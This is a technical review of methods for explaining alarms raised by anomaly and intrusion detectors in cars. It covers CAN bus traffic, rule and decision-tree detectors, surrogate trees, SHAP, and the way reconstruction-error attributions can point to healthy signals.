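# Explaining Anomaly Detectors in Vehicles

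## Alarms in vehicles and what it means to explain one

An anomaly detector in a vehicle is software that monitors the car's sensor readings or network messages and raises an alarm when they depart too far from normal. The cause may be a worn part or an intruder sending false messages on the car's internal network. Many current detectors are neural networks that output a number without a reason for it. Tian and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI for Network Intrusion Detection in Modern In-Vehicle Networks*, give the example of an autonomous car that makes an emergency manoeuvre because of an intrusion alert. Engineers must then be able to find out whether an attack or a sensor glitch triggered the alert. Maintenance crews want to know where to look, crash investigators want the order of events, and carmakers are legally required to detect and analyse attacks. Explanation methods try to give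 the reason for an alarm, but their designers mean different things by "explanation".

### Control units, messages and signals

Small computers called control units run a car's engine, brakes, steering and other functions. A modern car has 70 to 100 of them according to Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) in *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*, and from tens to over a hundred according to Tian and Wang. Most control units communicate over a CAN (Controller Area Network) bus, a shared wire for short messages. Bosch released the CAN standard in 1986, when separate wiring between each pair of units had become unwieldy.

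*SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bus works. The bus is a pair of wires, and the voltage difference between them represents the bits. No unit is in charge. Any unit may start sending when the bus is idle, and all the others receive the message. Each message carries an identifier, the ID, ahead of its contents. If two units start at the same moment, both send their IDs bit by bit until one sends a 0 and the other a 1. The 0 overrides the 1 electrically, the unit that sent the 1 stops, and the message with the lower ID goes through.

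Normally only one control unit sends a given ID, so a receiver can infer from the ID where a message came from. But CAN has no sender authentication, as *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (Althunayyan, Javed and Rana, 2025) points out, so any unit can transmit under another unit's ID. An explanation that traces an alarm only to an ID therefore identifies the unit that should have sent the message, but during an attack a different unit may have sent it.

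A message's payload, its contents, holds up to eight bytes and usually packs several signals together. A signal is one quantity over time, such as engine speed. *A comprehensive guide to CAN IDS data* (Verma, Bridges and colleagues, 2024; IDS stands for intrusion detection system) gives a typical arrangement in which one control unit sends engine speed, vehicle speed and odometer reading under one ID every 0.05 seconds, and the angles of the accelerator and brake pedals under another ID every 0.01 seconds. Pedal angles and engine speed thus arrive in different messages at different rates, and software has to line them up in time before they can be compared. *X-CANIDS* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this by keeping the latest payload of every ID in memory and copying the whole set at fixed intervals.

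Their detector needs the car's CAN database to turn payloads into signals. This file lists each signal's position and length in the payload, the scale and offset that convert the raw integer into physical units, and the permitted range. The entry for one Hyundai message, ID 902, divides eight bytes into four wheel speeds in km/h, two checksums and two counters. Carmakers keep these files secret and vary the encodings between models, so many detectors work on raw payload bits instead. An explanation can identify the front left wheel speed if the detector uses a database, as X-CANIDS does for its 107 signals. Otherwise it can only identify a location such as the third byte of ID 902, which someone with access to the carmaker's file has to translate.

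Newer cars are moving away from this layout. *AI-Enabled Hardware-in-the-Loop Validation for Automotive Cybersecurity* (Kordi, Fortier and Miled, 2026) describes designs in which a few powerful controllers take over the work of many small ones and an Ethernet backbone connects them. CAN and its faster successor CAN FD, which carries payloads of up to 64 bytes, may remain at the edges, where the sensors and actuators are.

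### From a window of readings to an alarm

A typical detector takes in a window, which is a short, recent stretch of data arranged as a table with one row per time step and one column per signal. It computes a single number from the window, the anomaly score $s$, and raises an alarm when $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The window then slides forward and the detector repeats the calculation.

Özdemir, İşyapar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in In-Vehicle Networks*, describe two common ways of getting a score out of a model of normal driving. The model may predict the next values from past ones, or it may compress the window and rebuild it from the compressed version. In both cases the score grows with the gap between what the sensors reported and what the model produced. With $x_i$ for the observed value of signal $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ for the model's value and $d$ signals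 in all, a simple version for one time step is

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

For a model that rebuilds its input, the difference $x_i - \hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction error of signal $i$. Models that assign probabilities to messages can instead use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed message.

Engineers choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more real trouble but produces more false alarms. Jeong and colleagues set theirs from the errors that remain on attack-free recordings after training, examining each signal separately. Some designs also require a delay and human confirmation. In *SDVDiag* (2026), a diagnosis system for the software services that run on a car's computers, the score must stay above the threshold for at least five seconds, and an engineer must confirm the alarm before any search for a cause begins.

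Özdemir and colleagues distinguish point anomalies, which are visible in a single sample, from collective anomalies, which appear only when several samples are considered together. Their example is a pair of successive speed values that are both within the car's limits but differ by more than the car could accelerate in the time between them. Either value could be wrong, and the data don't show which. The same difficulty arises between signals, and it is a large part of why anomalies are hard to explain.

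### Faults, attacks and what a detector trains on

A fault is a failure in the car itself. It often shows up as a mismatch between signals that normally move together. For example, *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025) describes a fuel injection rate that no longer fits the engine speed, which may mean that one of the sensors is failing.

Attacks are deliberate, and Verma and colleagues classify them by what happens to the messages. In a fabrication attack, the intruder adds messages while the legitimate unit keeps sending, so receivers get conflicting messages and the timing of the traffic changes. In a suspension attack, messages disappear. A masquerade attack combines the two: the intruder silences the real sender, then transmits in its place at the normal rate. The timing looks normal, and only the values can look wrong. A masqueraded throttle reading and a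 broken throttle sensor may therefore be indistinguishable to a detector that receives only decoded signals.

The public evidence mostly concerns attacks. Özdemir and colleagues found that the available CAN recordings serve research on intrusion detection or driver identification, and that recordings of fault conditions are lacking. Claims that a method explains faults in cars are therefore supported by less data than claims about attacks.

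Engineers can write a detector by hand as a list of rules, such as a check that messages with a given ID have the right number of bytes. Detectors that learn from data come in two main types, which need different kinds of explanation. A classifier trains on labelled examples of normal driving and of particular attacks or faults, and it outputs a label such as "spoofing". Explaining that output means saying what made the window resemble the spoofing examples in the training data. Classifiers are weak on anything outside their set of labels. A detector trained only on normal data can flag an attack that nobody has seen before, but its alarm doesn't identify the attack, so the explanation has to address how far the window is from normal. Such a detector will also flag rare but harmless events, so Verma and colleagues recorded some, such as a door opening while the car was moving, to test for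 false alarms. Terms for this second type vary. Özdemir and colleagues call training on normal data alone semi-supervised, while Jeong and colleagues call their own detector self-supervised.

### Three questions inside "why did the alarm go off?"

A person who asks why an alarm went off may want to know which inputs raised the detector's score for that alarm. The answer is a list of signals, perhaps with each signal's share of the score. Checking the list requires no knowledge of cars, since anyone who can run the detector can replace a listed signal with normal values and see whether the score falls.

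A developer is more likely to ask what pattern the detector has learned. The answer describes the detector's behaviour across all data, which *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) calls a global explanation, in contrast to a local explanation of a single case. The pattern may be a poor one. For example, if the car was standing still during every attack in the training recordings, a classifier could score very well by treating zero speed as a sign of attack. This is a shortcut, a pattern peculiar to a dataset that stands in for the property that defines the attack. It produces correct alarms for a bad reason, and testing on similar recordings will not expose it.

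A mechanic wants to know where the disturbance began in the vehicle. The origin may be a part, a connector, a control unit or a forged message, and the detector alone cannot identify it. Someone has to add knowledge of what causes what, for instance as a causal graph, or inspect the car. *SDVDiag* uses anomaly scores only to select the service that looks worst, then ranks the possible origins with a separate search through a causal graph.

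Li and colleagues draw a related distinction between what the user wants to find, what the detector reacts to, and what the explanation method treats as abnormal. In their example, a bank wants to find fraud, but its detector reacts to unusually high payments or new locations, and the explanation method attributes the alarm to a different feature, the payment having taken place at midnight.

Work on vehicles and machines often treats which inputs raised the anomaly score and where the anomaly originated as the same question. *ABIGX* (2023), a framework for explaining fault detection, describes diagnosis as finding a fault's root cause by working out how much each variable contributes to the detection index, another name for the anomaly score. Jeong and colleagues call a detector explainable when its result shows which signal or control unit an attack has affected, but their method measures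 which signals the model failed to reconstruct. These are often the signals the attack affected, especially when the attacker alters only one, but not always.

### How a correct answer about the score can mislead about the cause

Tampering with one message in a car can change how other parts of the car behave. Verma and colleagues drove a real car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which the wheels turn while the car stays put, and injected four false and very different wheel speeds into its network. The accelerator stopped having any effect. A detector that compares the accelerator pedal with the car's response would raise its score because of that mismatch. An explanation that listed the pedal and engine signals would describe the detector correctly, even though the tampering was in the wheel-speed message.

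The origin may also be missing from the data. In another of their experiments, the accelerator attack, the car speeds up to a fixed speed and holds it whatever the driver does with the pedal, until the driver touches the brake. When the driver releases the brake, the car accelerates again. The recordings start after the exploit and contain no injected messages, since every message comes from the car's own control units. A method that divides the score among the recorded signals therefore cannot identify the exploit, however accurately it does so.

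The detector's arithmetic can also cause errors, through an effect that specialists in fault diagnosis call smearing. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes it for detectors built on linear correlations between sensors: a fault in one variable raises the contributions of others, sometimes above its own. In an invented example, a model has learned that the second of two sensors reads three quarters of the first. Both true values are 0, but the first sensor is broken and reads 1. The model rebuilds the readings as the nearest pair that fits the learned relation, which is 0.64 and 0.48. The error is then 0.36 for the broken sensor and 0.48 for the healthy one, so the healthy sensor contributes more to the score.

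The aircraft study also covers a corrected measure, which calculates how far the score would drop if only one reading could change. With this measure, no healthy sensor can rank above the faulty one when exactly one sensor is at fault. Real mechanical faults often break that condition, because a valve that is actually open changes several true readings at once. Smearing also occurs outside linear models. According to *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019), which tries to reduce smearing in recurrent neural networks, it affects any method that uses the gaps between expected and observed values to identify faulty sensors.

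It therefore helps to judge an explanation's faithfulness and usefulness separately. A faithful explanation reflects what the detector actually used. A developer needs this even when the explanation is absurd, because an absurd reason can reveal that the detector relies on a shortcut. A mechanic needs an explanation that leads to the right part, and a faithful list that spreads contributions across many sensors may send them to a healthy one. An explanation can also describe the car correctly without reflecting the detector's reasons. Li and colleagues discuss cases in which the detector is unavailable, for instance because its design is confidential, and the method can explain only the data. The result may be informative, but nobody can tell whether it matches the detector's reasons.

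### The example: a throttle that opens without the pedal

One invented alarm is enough to compare very different methods. It occurs in a car with three signals: the position of the accelerator pedal, the opening of the throttle (the valve that lets air into the engine) and the engine speed. Because their units differ, all three are put on a common scale, where 0 is the normal value with the foot off the pedal and one unit is a comparable change in each signal. In normal driving, the throttle opening stays close to the pedal position, and the engine speed stays close to the throttle opening. Cruise control is off, because it can legitimately open the throttle when the driver isn't pressing the pedal.

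At the moment of the alarm, the readings are pedal = 0, throttle = 3 and engine speed = 3.5. None of these values is strange by itself, since a driver who presses the pedal to 3 would produce a similar throttle and engine speed. The throttle valve may have stuck open, someone may have sent a forged command to open it, or the driver may be pressing the pedal while the pedal signal on the bus falsely stays at 0. The person who receives the alarm wants to know which signal is to blame, but the detector has only these three numbers and what it learned from normal driving.

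## Decision trees and rules

Some detectors need no separate explanation method, because an engineer wrote their logic as explicit rules and the rule that fired explains the alarm. The simplest rule is a range limit, which raises an alarm when a signal leaves its permitted interval. Range limits don't catch the throttle that opens without the pedal, because pedal = 0, throttle = 3 and engine speed = 3.5 are each ordinary on their own.

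A plausibility check compares signals that ought to agree. Rieke (2021) gives two examples from attacks on speed signals. Setting the left front wheel's speed to zero creates a mismatch with the right front wheel, and setting the speedometer to zero creates a mismatch with the distance the car covers. For the throttle, an engineer might write "raise an alarm if throttle − pedal > 1.5". The difference is 3, so this rule fires. A similar check between throttle and engine speed would pass, since 3 and 3.5 are close. A mechanic can guess from both results that the valve is really open, not closed with a throttle sensor reading high. The mechanic still can't tell from these checks whether the valve is stuck, the command was forged or the pedal signal is false.

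Timing rules ignore the values in messages. Most CAN IDs repeat at a fixed interval, so extra messages shorten the gaps. *Time-Based CAN Intrusion Detection Benchmark* (Blevins, Moriano and colleagues, 2021) tested two such rules on recordings of real attacks on a car. One marks a message as malicious when three of the last six gaps for its ID were at most 44% of the normal average. The other does so when the ID's last six messages, which normally span five average gaps, arrived within 3.5 average gaps. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack messages caught, were 0.986 and 0.990. Two other, more elaborate methods fitted probability distributions to the gaps and scored only 0.26 and 0.28.

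Those scores somewhat overstate the rules' performance, because Blevins and colleagues picked the thresholds that did best on the test recordings, all from one car. Even so, the better rule would produce about 70 false alarms a minute on their data. Their own figure of 1,821 mistakenly applies the 1.4% error share to every message on the bus instead of only to the messages the rule marked. The rules also depend on the intruder adding messages. A forged throttle command sent alongside the genuine ones would shorten the gaps between messages, and the explanation would consist of an ID and a list of gaps. A masquerade attack, which keeps the normal timing, would not trigger either rule.

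Writing rules by hand is slow, so some researchers derive them from recordings of normal traffic. *Towards Practical Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* describes two such rules. The first compares the length of each message's data field with the lengths seen in attack-free traffic. The second sorts the fields under each message ID into constants, counters, fields with a few possible values, and sensor data, so a change in a field classed as constant is suspicious.

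*ATHENA* (2025) mines if-then rules that hold throughout normal driving, such as "if the pedal is at 0, the throttle is below 1.5". Each rule must pass a test of statistical significance, because a rule that held by chance in the recordings will cause false alarms later. *ATHENA* also drops redundant rules, which slow the detector down without catching anything more. For instance, "if the pedal is at 0 and the headlights are on, the throttle is below 1.5" adds nothing to the pedal rule above. A significance test can't remove every accidental rule, though. For example, "the headlights are off" will pass easily if all the recordings come from daytime drives.

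### How a decision tree grows

A decision tree is a set of nested threshold tests that an algorithm derives from labelled examples. The algorithm starts with all the examples in one group and looks for the single test that best separates the labels. It then repeats the search inside each resulting group. To compare tests, it needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is the Gini impurity,

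$$G = 1 - \sum_{k} p_k^2 ,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group with label $k$. A group with only one label has $G = 0$, and an even mix of two labels has $G = 0.5$.

Take 100 invented windows, of which 80 are normal and 20 come from cars whose throttle opened without the pedal. The impurity is $1 - 0.8^2 - 0.2^2 = 0.32$. The test "throttle above 2" puts 30 windows on one side: all 20 faulty ones, plus 10 in which the driver was pressing hard. The other 70 windows are all normal. The first group has impurity $1 - (2/3)^2 - (1/3)^2 = 0.444$ and the second has 0, so the average, weighted by group size, is

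$$0.30 \times 0.444 + 0.70 \times 0 = 0.133 .$$

The test "pedal at most 1" does worse, because it groups the 20 faulty windows with 50 normal ones and lowers the weighted impurity only to 0.286. The algorithm therefore splits on the throttle first. Among the 30 windows with throttle above 2, the pedal test separates the faulty windows from the hard-driving ones perfectly, and the tree is complete.

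The example alarm, with throttle = 3 and pedal = 0, ends in the leaf for throttle faults because throttle is above 2 and pedal is at most 1. This path fully explains the detector's decision, since the tree applied no other tests to the window and did not use engine speed.

### What a path leaves out

A decision tree's path shows which thresholds the readings crossed, but not why the thresholds have those values. A limit of 2, for example, is just where the training examples happened to separate. A label such as "throttle fault" is only as specific as the labels in the training data.

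The tree is also narrower than the engineer's rule, "throttle exceeds pedal by more than 1.5", because each of its tests compares one signal with one number, while the rule compares two signals. With pedal = 3 and throttle = 6, the driver gets twice the throttle requested, yet the tree labels the window as normal because the pedal is above 1. To cover such cases, the tree must approximate the rule's diagonal boundary with a staircase. If the pedal scale runs from 0 to 10 and the steps are one unit wide, the tree needs nine tests to locate the pedal and ten throttle thresholds, one per step. The first step is "throttle above 2 and pedal at most 1", and the fifth is "throttle above 6 and pedal between 4 and 5". The thresholds are still off by up to half a unit, and halving that error takes 39 tests instead of 19. If an engineer supplies the difference throttle − pedal as an extra input, one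 test is enough, and the path describes the actual problem. A tree's readability therefore depends heavily on the inputs people prepare for it.

Small changes in the data can also alter the path. Engine speed follows the throttle, so a split on engine speed is nearly as good in the invented data. If "engine speed above 2.2" selects the 20 faulty windows and 11 normal ones, its weighted impurity is 0.142, against 0.133 for the throttle split. Adding two normal windows in which the throttle has just passed 2 and the engine hasn't caught up changes these figures to 0.139 for engine speed and 0.147 for the throttle, so the tree now tests engine speed first. Both trees classify every window correctly, but the second tree's explanation for the alarm is "engine speed above 2.2, pedal at most 1", which may lead a mechanic to start with the wrong part.

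Paths also take effort to read. *Explaining Tree Model Decisions in Natural Language for Network Intrusion Detection* (2023), which concerns ordinary computer networks, found that plain-language explanations helped people better understand a tree's decision boundaries, the points where its label changes.

### Tree and rule detectors for vehicles

In 2023 Gail, Rieke, Fenzl and Krauß evaluated decision trees on traffic from SOME/IP, a protocol that lets programs on different control units use each other's services over Ethernet. *X-SPUR* (Kim and Jeong, 2026) compares fourteen earlier detectors for automotive Ethernet and lists only the SOME/IP tree as both explainable by design and able to trace an alarm to a single packet field. Seven of the others narrow an anomaly down only to a window of traffic.

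A year earlier, an overlapping group had laid out the approach in *Decision Tree-Based Rule Derivation for Intrusion Detection in Safety-Critical Automotive Systems* (Buschlinger, Rieke and colleagues, 2022). They note that engineers must validate a safety-critical system before approval, so an intrusion detector's decisions have to be traceable. They therefore use a decision tree to generate candidate rules, from which experts build a rule set. An efficient rule engine like Snort, a widely used intrusion detector, then applies the rule set. The experts can discard thresholds that make no engineering sense, which an automatically grown tree would keep.

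Other work uses genetic programming instead of growing a tree step by step. The program keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and recombines and mutates the better ones. *In-vehicle detection of targeted CAN bus attacks* (2021) applies this to decision trees to detect attacks whose specific payloads are usually missing from training data. *RulEth* (Gail, Rieke and Fenzl, 2023) evolves rules over windows of Ethernet packets. Engineers can test each rule separately and drop the weak ones, and a person approves the rules before use. Each alert contains the rule and the packets responsible. The abstract says that alerts include the "root cause" of an anomaly, which means the pattern that made the traffic count as anomalous, not the place where a fault began. Gail and colleagues report that their rules work well on most of the attacks they studied, and they use design flaws in a public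 dataset to argue for models that people can check.

Most of these detectors need labelled examples of attacks, and Kim and Jeong point out that a new kind of attack has none by definition. In *Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle CAN Networks*, Ghadi and Mohd (2026) say that decision trees and similar methods are transparent and need little computing power, but that their reliance on hand-made features limits them against unseen attacks. Labelled data is even scarcer for mechanical faults, since there are hardly any public recordings of stuck throttles.

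Engineers often combine many trees to detect more anomalies. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the data, considers a random choice of features at each split, and combines the trees' votes. Boosting grows trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) describes earlier work that fed CAN IDs and payloads to decision trees, random forests and similar classifiers and reached 99.9% accuracy, but with too much delay for real-time use.

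Combining many trees loses the single path that explains one tree's decision. If 170 of 200 trees vote for "throttle fault", there are 170 paths, some through the throttle and some through engine speed, and no short statement covers them all. Kim and Jeong's comparison reflects this, listing the explainability of one boosted-tree detector as limited and that of another as absent. Developers can still add up how much each feature reduced impurity across the forest, or calculate Shapley values, which divide one output among the inputs. Both methods rank the features instead of giving a rule.

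### Surrogate trees

A surrogate tree describes a neural network, which remains the detector. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) introduced TRUSTEE, a tool for building such trees, in *AI/ML for Network Security*. It runs a trained model on its training data and grows a tree to predict the model's outputs instead of the true labels. It then finds samples on which the tree and the model disagree, adds them to the tree's training set with the model's outputs as labels, and grows the tree again. Because trees are unstable, it repeats the whole process several times, keeps the tree that agrees best with the others, and prunes it to its main branches. Jacobs and colleagues used the results to find published models that relied on shortcuts or spurious correlations, or that were vulnerable to data unlike their training data.

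The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree $T$ and the network $f$ give the same output:

$$F = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,T(x_i) = f(x_i)\,\right] .$$

Each term in the sum is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. The sum doesn't use the true labels, so a good surrogate also copies the network's mistakes.

A surrogate tree with high fidelity on test data can still disagree with the network on new faults. Suppose a network raises an alarm when the throttle exceeds the pedal by 1.5, while its surrogate tests "engine speed above 2.2 and pedal at most 1". In the invented recordings, engine speed always follows the throttle, so the two can agree on every window. Then a throttle sensor fails and reads 3 while the valve is closed and the pedal and engine speed are at 0. The network raises an alarm and the tree doesn't. The recordings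 could not reveal this difference because throttle and engine speed never diverged in them.

### A surrogate tree for a CAN detector

In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Building Trust in Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems Through XAI Methods*, Fu (2026) applies TRUSTEE to a vehicle detector and checks the tree against a second method. The detector is a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters along a sequence. It takes a window of 64 consecutive CAN messages with 82 features each, including the ID, the payload bytes, which of ten bus interfaces carried the message, and the time since the last message with the same ID on the same interface. The data come from CarDS, a set of recordings from a car built in 2020. The network classified 96.1% of the 544,671 test windows correctly and caught 76.9% of the attack windows.

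Fu fitted the tree on 10,000 training windows and measured its fidelity on 10,000 test windows. Pruning left a single split, which labels a window as an attack if the shortest gap between two messages with the same ID and interface is at most 3.41 milliseconds. This split lowers the impurity on the fitting data from 0.125 to 0.069. The pruned tree has three nodes and agreed with the network on 96.1% of the test windows, slightly more than the 95.4% for the unpruned tree of 95 nodes.

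As a baseline for those figures, a tree that always outputs "normal" would have a fidelity of 89%, because the network labelled 8,904 of the 10,000 windows as normal. The disagreements are also concentrated in the alarms, which are the cases that need explaining. The three-node tree missed 376 of the network's 1,096 alarms.

| Type of recording | Attack windows the network caught, full test set | Network alarms among the 10,000 windows | Alarms the three-node tree missed |
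|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (flooding the bus) | 99.9% | 238 | 0 |
| Replay of old messages | 93.0% | 452 | 18 |
| Injection with valid counters and checksums | 91.2% | 14 | 2 |
| Misuse of the diagnostic protocol UDS | 99.5% | 141 | 141 |
| Fuzzing (random contents or IDs) | 67.6% | 192 | 158 |
| Spoofing | 33.0% | 5 | 4 |
| Masquerade by a device wired into the bus | 10.7% | 46 | 45 |
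| Attack-free driving | – | 8 | 8 |

The tree explains well why the network reacts to floods and replays, which add messages to the bus, but it explains none of the 141 alarms about UDS, the protocol that workshop tools use to communicate with control units. The 95-node tree recovers 140 of these alarms but misses 153 of the 192 in the fuzzing recordings. Some of its branches are 17 tests deep and involve conditions such as the spread of payload byte 12 within the window, which few readers could translate into a reason for an alarm.

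One branch near the top of the larger tree labels a window without a short gap as an attack if any message came from the interface can9. In the test sample, this rule applied to 147 windows, of which 140 contained UDS attacks and 7 were normal. Traffic on can9 doesn't define an attack, so the tree appears to have learned a shortcut from the recordings.

To check whether the network itself used the shortcut or only the tree did, Fu applied SHAP, which uses Shapley values to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the network's output. Across the 147 windows, the can9 feature had the largest average effect of the 82 features. In windows that the tree had flagged for short gaps, it ranked 73rd. SHAP and the tree analyse the network's behaviour differently, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the rule came only from the tree. Fu suggests retraining the network without the can9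 feature. This would be a more direct test, because a network that depends on the feature should then get worse at detecting UDS attacks.

SHAP also shows that the tree and the network use message timing differently. In a replay window that the network caught, the time since the last message with the same ID was shorter than average, and this feature contributed 8.28 of a net rise of 9.39 in the network's raw output. In a masquerade window that the network missed, the same feature was again below average, but it pushed the output towards "normal". The network weighs this time together with other features, and only the tree uses the fixed limit of 3.41 milliseconds. The tree could not have copied the network's procedure, because Fu gave it summary statistics for each window, such as means and minima, which don't preserve the order of the messages or which values occurred together in one message.

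## Splitting the anomaly score among the signals

Many detectors compute their anomaly score as a sum with one term per signal. This makes them simpler to explain than with surrogate trees or SHAP, which both examine a detector from outside. With the squared-error score, signal $i$ adds $(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$, so sorting the signals by this term shows which of them raised the score. This ranking is faithful to the detector, which adds up exactly these terms. It leads to the correct part of the vehicle only if the expected values $\hat{x}_i$ are sensible.

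The simplest choice is to expect 0 for every signal, which is the normal value when the driver's foot is off the pedal. For the throttle alarm, the terms are then 0 for the pedal, 9 for the throttle and 12.25 for the engine speed. Engine speed gets the largest share, 58% of the score, although the engine is only responding to the open throttle. This detector also could not reliably pick out the fault, because a driver who presses the pedal to 3 produces readings of about 3, 3 and 3.5 and a score of 30.25, while the fault scores only 21.25. The expected values therefore have to come from a model of how the signals move together. A common choice is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it.

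### Putting errors on a common scale

Reconstruction errors of different signals are rarely directly comparable. A steering angle can change quickly and be hard to reconstruct, while a coolant temperature barely moves, so an error of 0.1 may be routine for the steering angle and alarming for the coolant temperature. According to *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection via Dual-Branch Reconstruction* (2026), normal signals that are hard to reconstruct often distort the anomaly score. Without a correction, these signals would also rank at the top of every explanation. The usual correction compares each error with the errors that the same signal produced in normal driving.

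One way to make the signals' errors comparable is to divide each by its usual size. If a signal's squared error is normally about 0.1 and is now 0.9, the ratio is 9. Another way is to convert the error to a p-value, the share of normal windows in which that signal's error was at least as large. If 10 of 10,000 normal windows had such an error, the p-value is 0.001, and its negative natural logarithm, 6.9, can serve as the signal's term in the score. However, if three signals all have larger errors than any in the 10,000 windows, they get the same smallest p-value and tie for first place, whereas ratios would still rank them.

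Some models build the scaling in. Instead of a single expected value, they output a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each signal. With a normal distribution, the surprisal of the observed value is

$$-\log p(x_i) = \frac{(x_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

The first term is the squared error divided by twice the variance, so the same error counts for less when the model assigns the signal a larger variance. If the model treats the signals as independent given their means and standard deviations, their surprisals add up to the score for the whole set of readings.

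### From decoded signals to a ranking: X-CANIDS

Jeong and colleagues used the ratio method in X-CANIDS, which they built for a 2017 Hyundai Sonata. The car's chassis bus carried 62 message IDs, and the CAN database divides their payloads into 688 signals. Many of these never changed during a drive, and others were counters or checksums that a simple rule can verify. Removing them left 107 signals from 35 IDs. X-CANIDS scales every value to between 0 and 1 using the ranges in the database.

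Every 5 milliseconds, the software copies the latest values of all 107 signals. A window holds 150 copies, or 0.75 seconds of driving. The autoencoder compresses the window's 16,050 numbers into 250 and rebuilds the window from those 250. Jeong and colleagues trained it on just under two hours of attack-free driving in Seoul.

For each signal, the software computes the mean squared error over the window, $l_i$. It divides this by a limit for the signal, the mean plus three standard deviations of its errors on the training drives:

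$$r_i = \frac{l_i}{\bar{l}_i + 3\sigma_i} .$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the errors, not of the signal. The anomaly score is the largest $r_i$ rather than their sum, so one badly rebuilt signal can raise an alarm, and the explanation is the name of that signal. Jeong and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 28.2, the 99.3rd percentile of the score on a separate attack-free drive. This means individual signals sometimes exceeded their own limits many times over without any attack.

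To test the detector, they inserted simulated attacks into a recording of another drive. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, was 0.9929. This is probably a little optimistic, because they had picked the sampling interval and window length that did best against attacks of this kind. Fabrication and masquerade attacks on single IDs gave an average F1 score of 0.96, but for one power steering ID the detector caught only 4% of the attack windows, which left almost nothing to explain. It also caught only a third of the windows in suspension attacks, because the software keeps treating the last payload of a silenced message as current.

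For the explanations, Jeong and colleagues describe six attacks on the same recording. The IDs in the table are hexadecimal.

| Simulated attack | Signal that stood out most | Other signals with high ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages under many IDs (fuzzing) | Odometer | Almost all |
| Forged engine speed in ID 556 | The forged signal | Three other engine-speed signals |
| Forged messages with ID 162 | An engine-speed signal in that message | Two more signals in that message |
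| Masqueraded vehicle speed in ID 316 | The forged signal | Other speed signals, including all four wheel speeds |
| Suspension of ID 556 | A vehicle-speed signal in that message, but only when the car's speed differed from 68 km/h | None described |
| Forged coolant temperature in ID 329 | The forged signal | None described |

In all five attacks on a single message, the signal that stood out belonged to the attacked message. That is a good result, but five chosen cases don't give a hit rate. Jeong and colleagues ran 105 attacks on single IDs to measure detection, but they don't report how often the right signal came first. Under fuzzing, no single signal would be the right answer, so an expert would have to recognise the attack from the number of signals with high ratios. The odometer may have come first because its readings change slowly, so its usual error is tiny and dividing by it turns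 any jump into a very large ratio.

*CANShield* (Shahriar, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar detector that outsiders can use without the carmaker's database. It can work from an approximate database that reverse-engineering software derives from the car's own traffic. The detector uses signals rather than raw bits because decoding combines many bits into a single number with a physical meaning. It uses several autoencoders to analyze the signals on different time scales.

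### Why healthy signals get large errors

The masquerade row of the table shows smearing. Only the vehicle speed in ID 316 was false. The attack existed only in the altered recording, so the car never reacted to it and the four wheel speeds were genuine. The model still rebuilt them badly, because it had learned to rebuild each speed partly from the others, and the vehicle speed was now wrong.

In the throttle example, suppose an autoencoder can keep only one number for the three signals. The signals are nearly equal in normal driving, so it keeps their average and uses that as the rebuilt value of each. *Neural Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2017) explains that an autoencoder with linear units is closely related to principal component analysis, which looks for the few directions along which data vary most. Here, the main direction is all three signals rising together. In the alarm,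 the signals are 0, 3 and 3.5, so each is rebuilt as their average, 2.17.

| Signal | Reading | Squared deviation from 0 | Rebuilt value | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal | 0 | 0 | 2.17 | 4.69 |
| Throttle | 3 | 9 | 2.17 | 0.69 |
| Engine speed | 3.5 | 12.25 | 2.17 | 1.78 |

The autoencoder solves the detection problem. A driver who presses the pedal to 3 now scores only 0.17, while the fault scores 7.17. But the pedal, which previously had no deviation, contributes 65% of the fault's score. The errors work like a majority vote, and the pedal disagrees with the throttle and engine speed. Ranking the pedal first is wrong if the valve has stuck open, because the pedal sensor is then healthy and correctly reports that nobody is pressing it. The same ranking would be right if the driver were pressing the pedal and the bus carried a false 0. The three readings are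 the same in both cases, so no rule for ranking these errors can be right in both.

Normalising the errors doesn't remove the problem. If the usual squared errors are 0.2 for the pedal, 0.1 for the throttle and 0.5 for the engine speed, dividing by them gives ratios of 23.5, 6.9 and 3.6. The throttle now ranks above the engine speed, but the pedal still ranks first.

The corrected measure from *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* doesn't help either, because it still ranks the pedal first. Changing only the pedal, to 3.25, lowers the score from 7.17 to 0.13. The best change to the throttle alone lowers it only to 6.13, and the best change to the engine speed alone lowers it to 4.5.

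Even when the correction ranks the faulty variable first, it can also assign high contributions to healthy ones. In an experiment with a biased sensor in *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020), the faulty variable stood out, but four healthy variables also had high contributions. Adding a penalty that favours short lists of variables removed most of these false contributions, but one remained too large to ignore.

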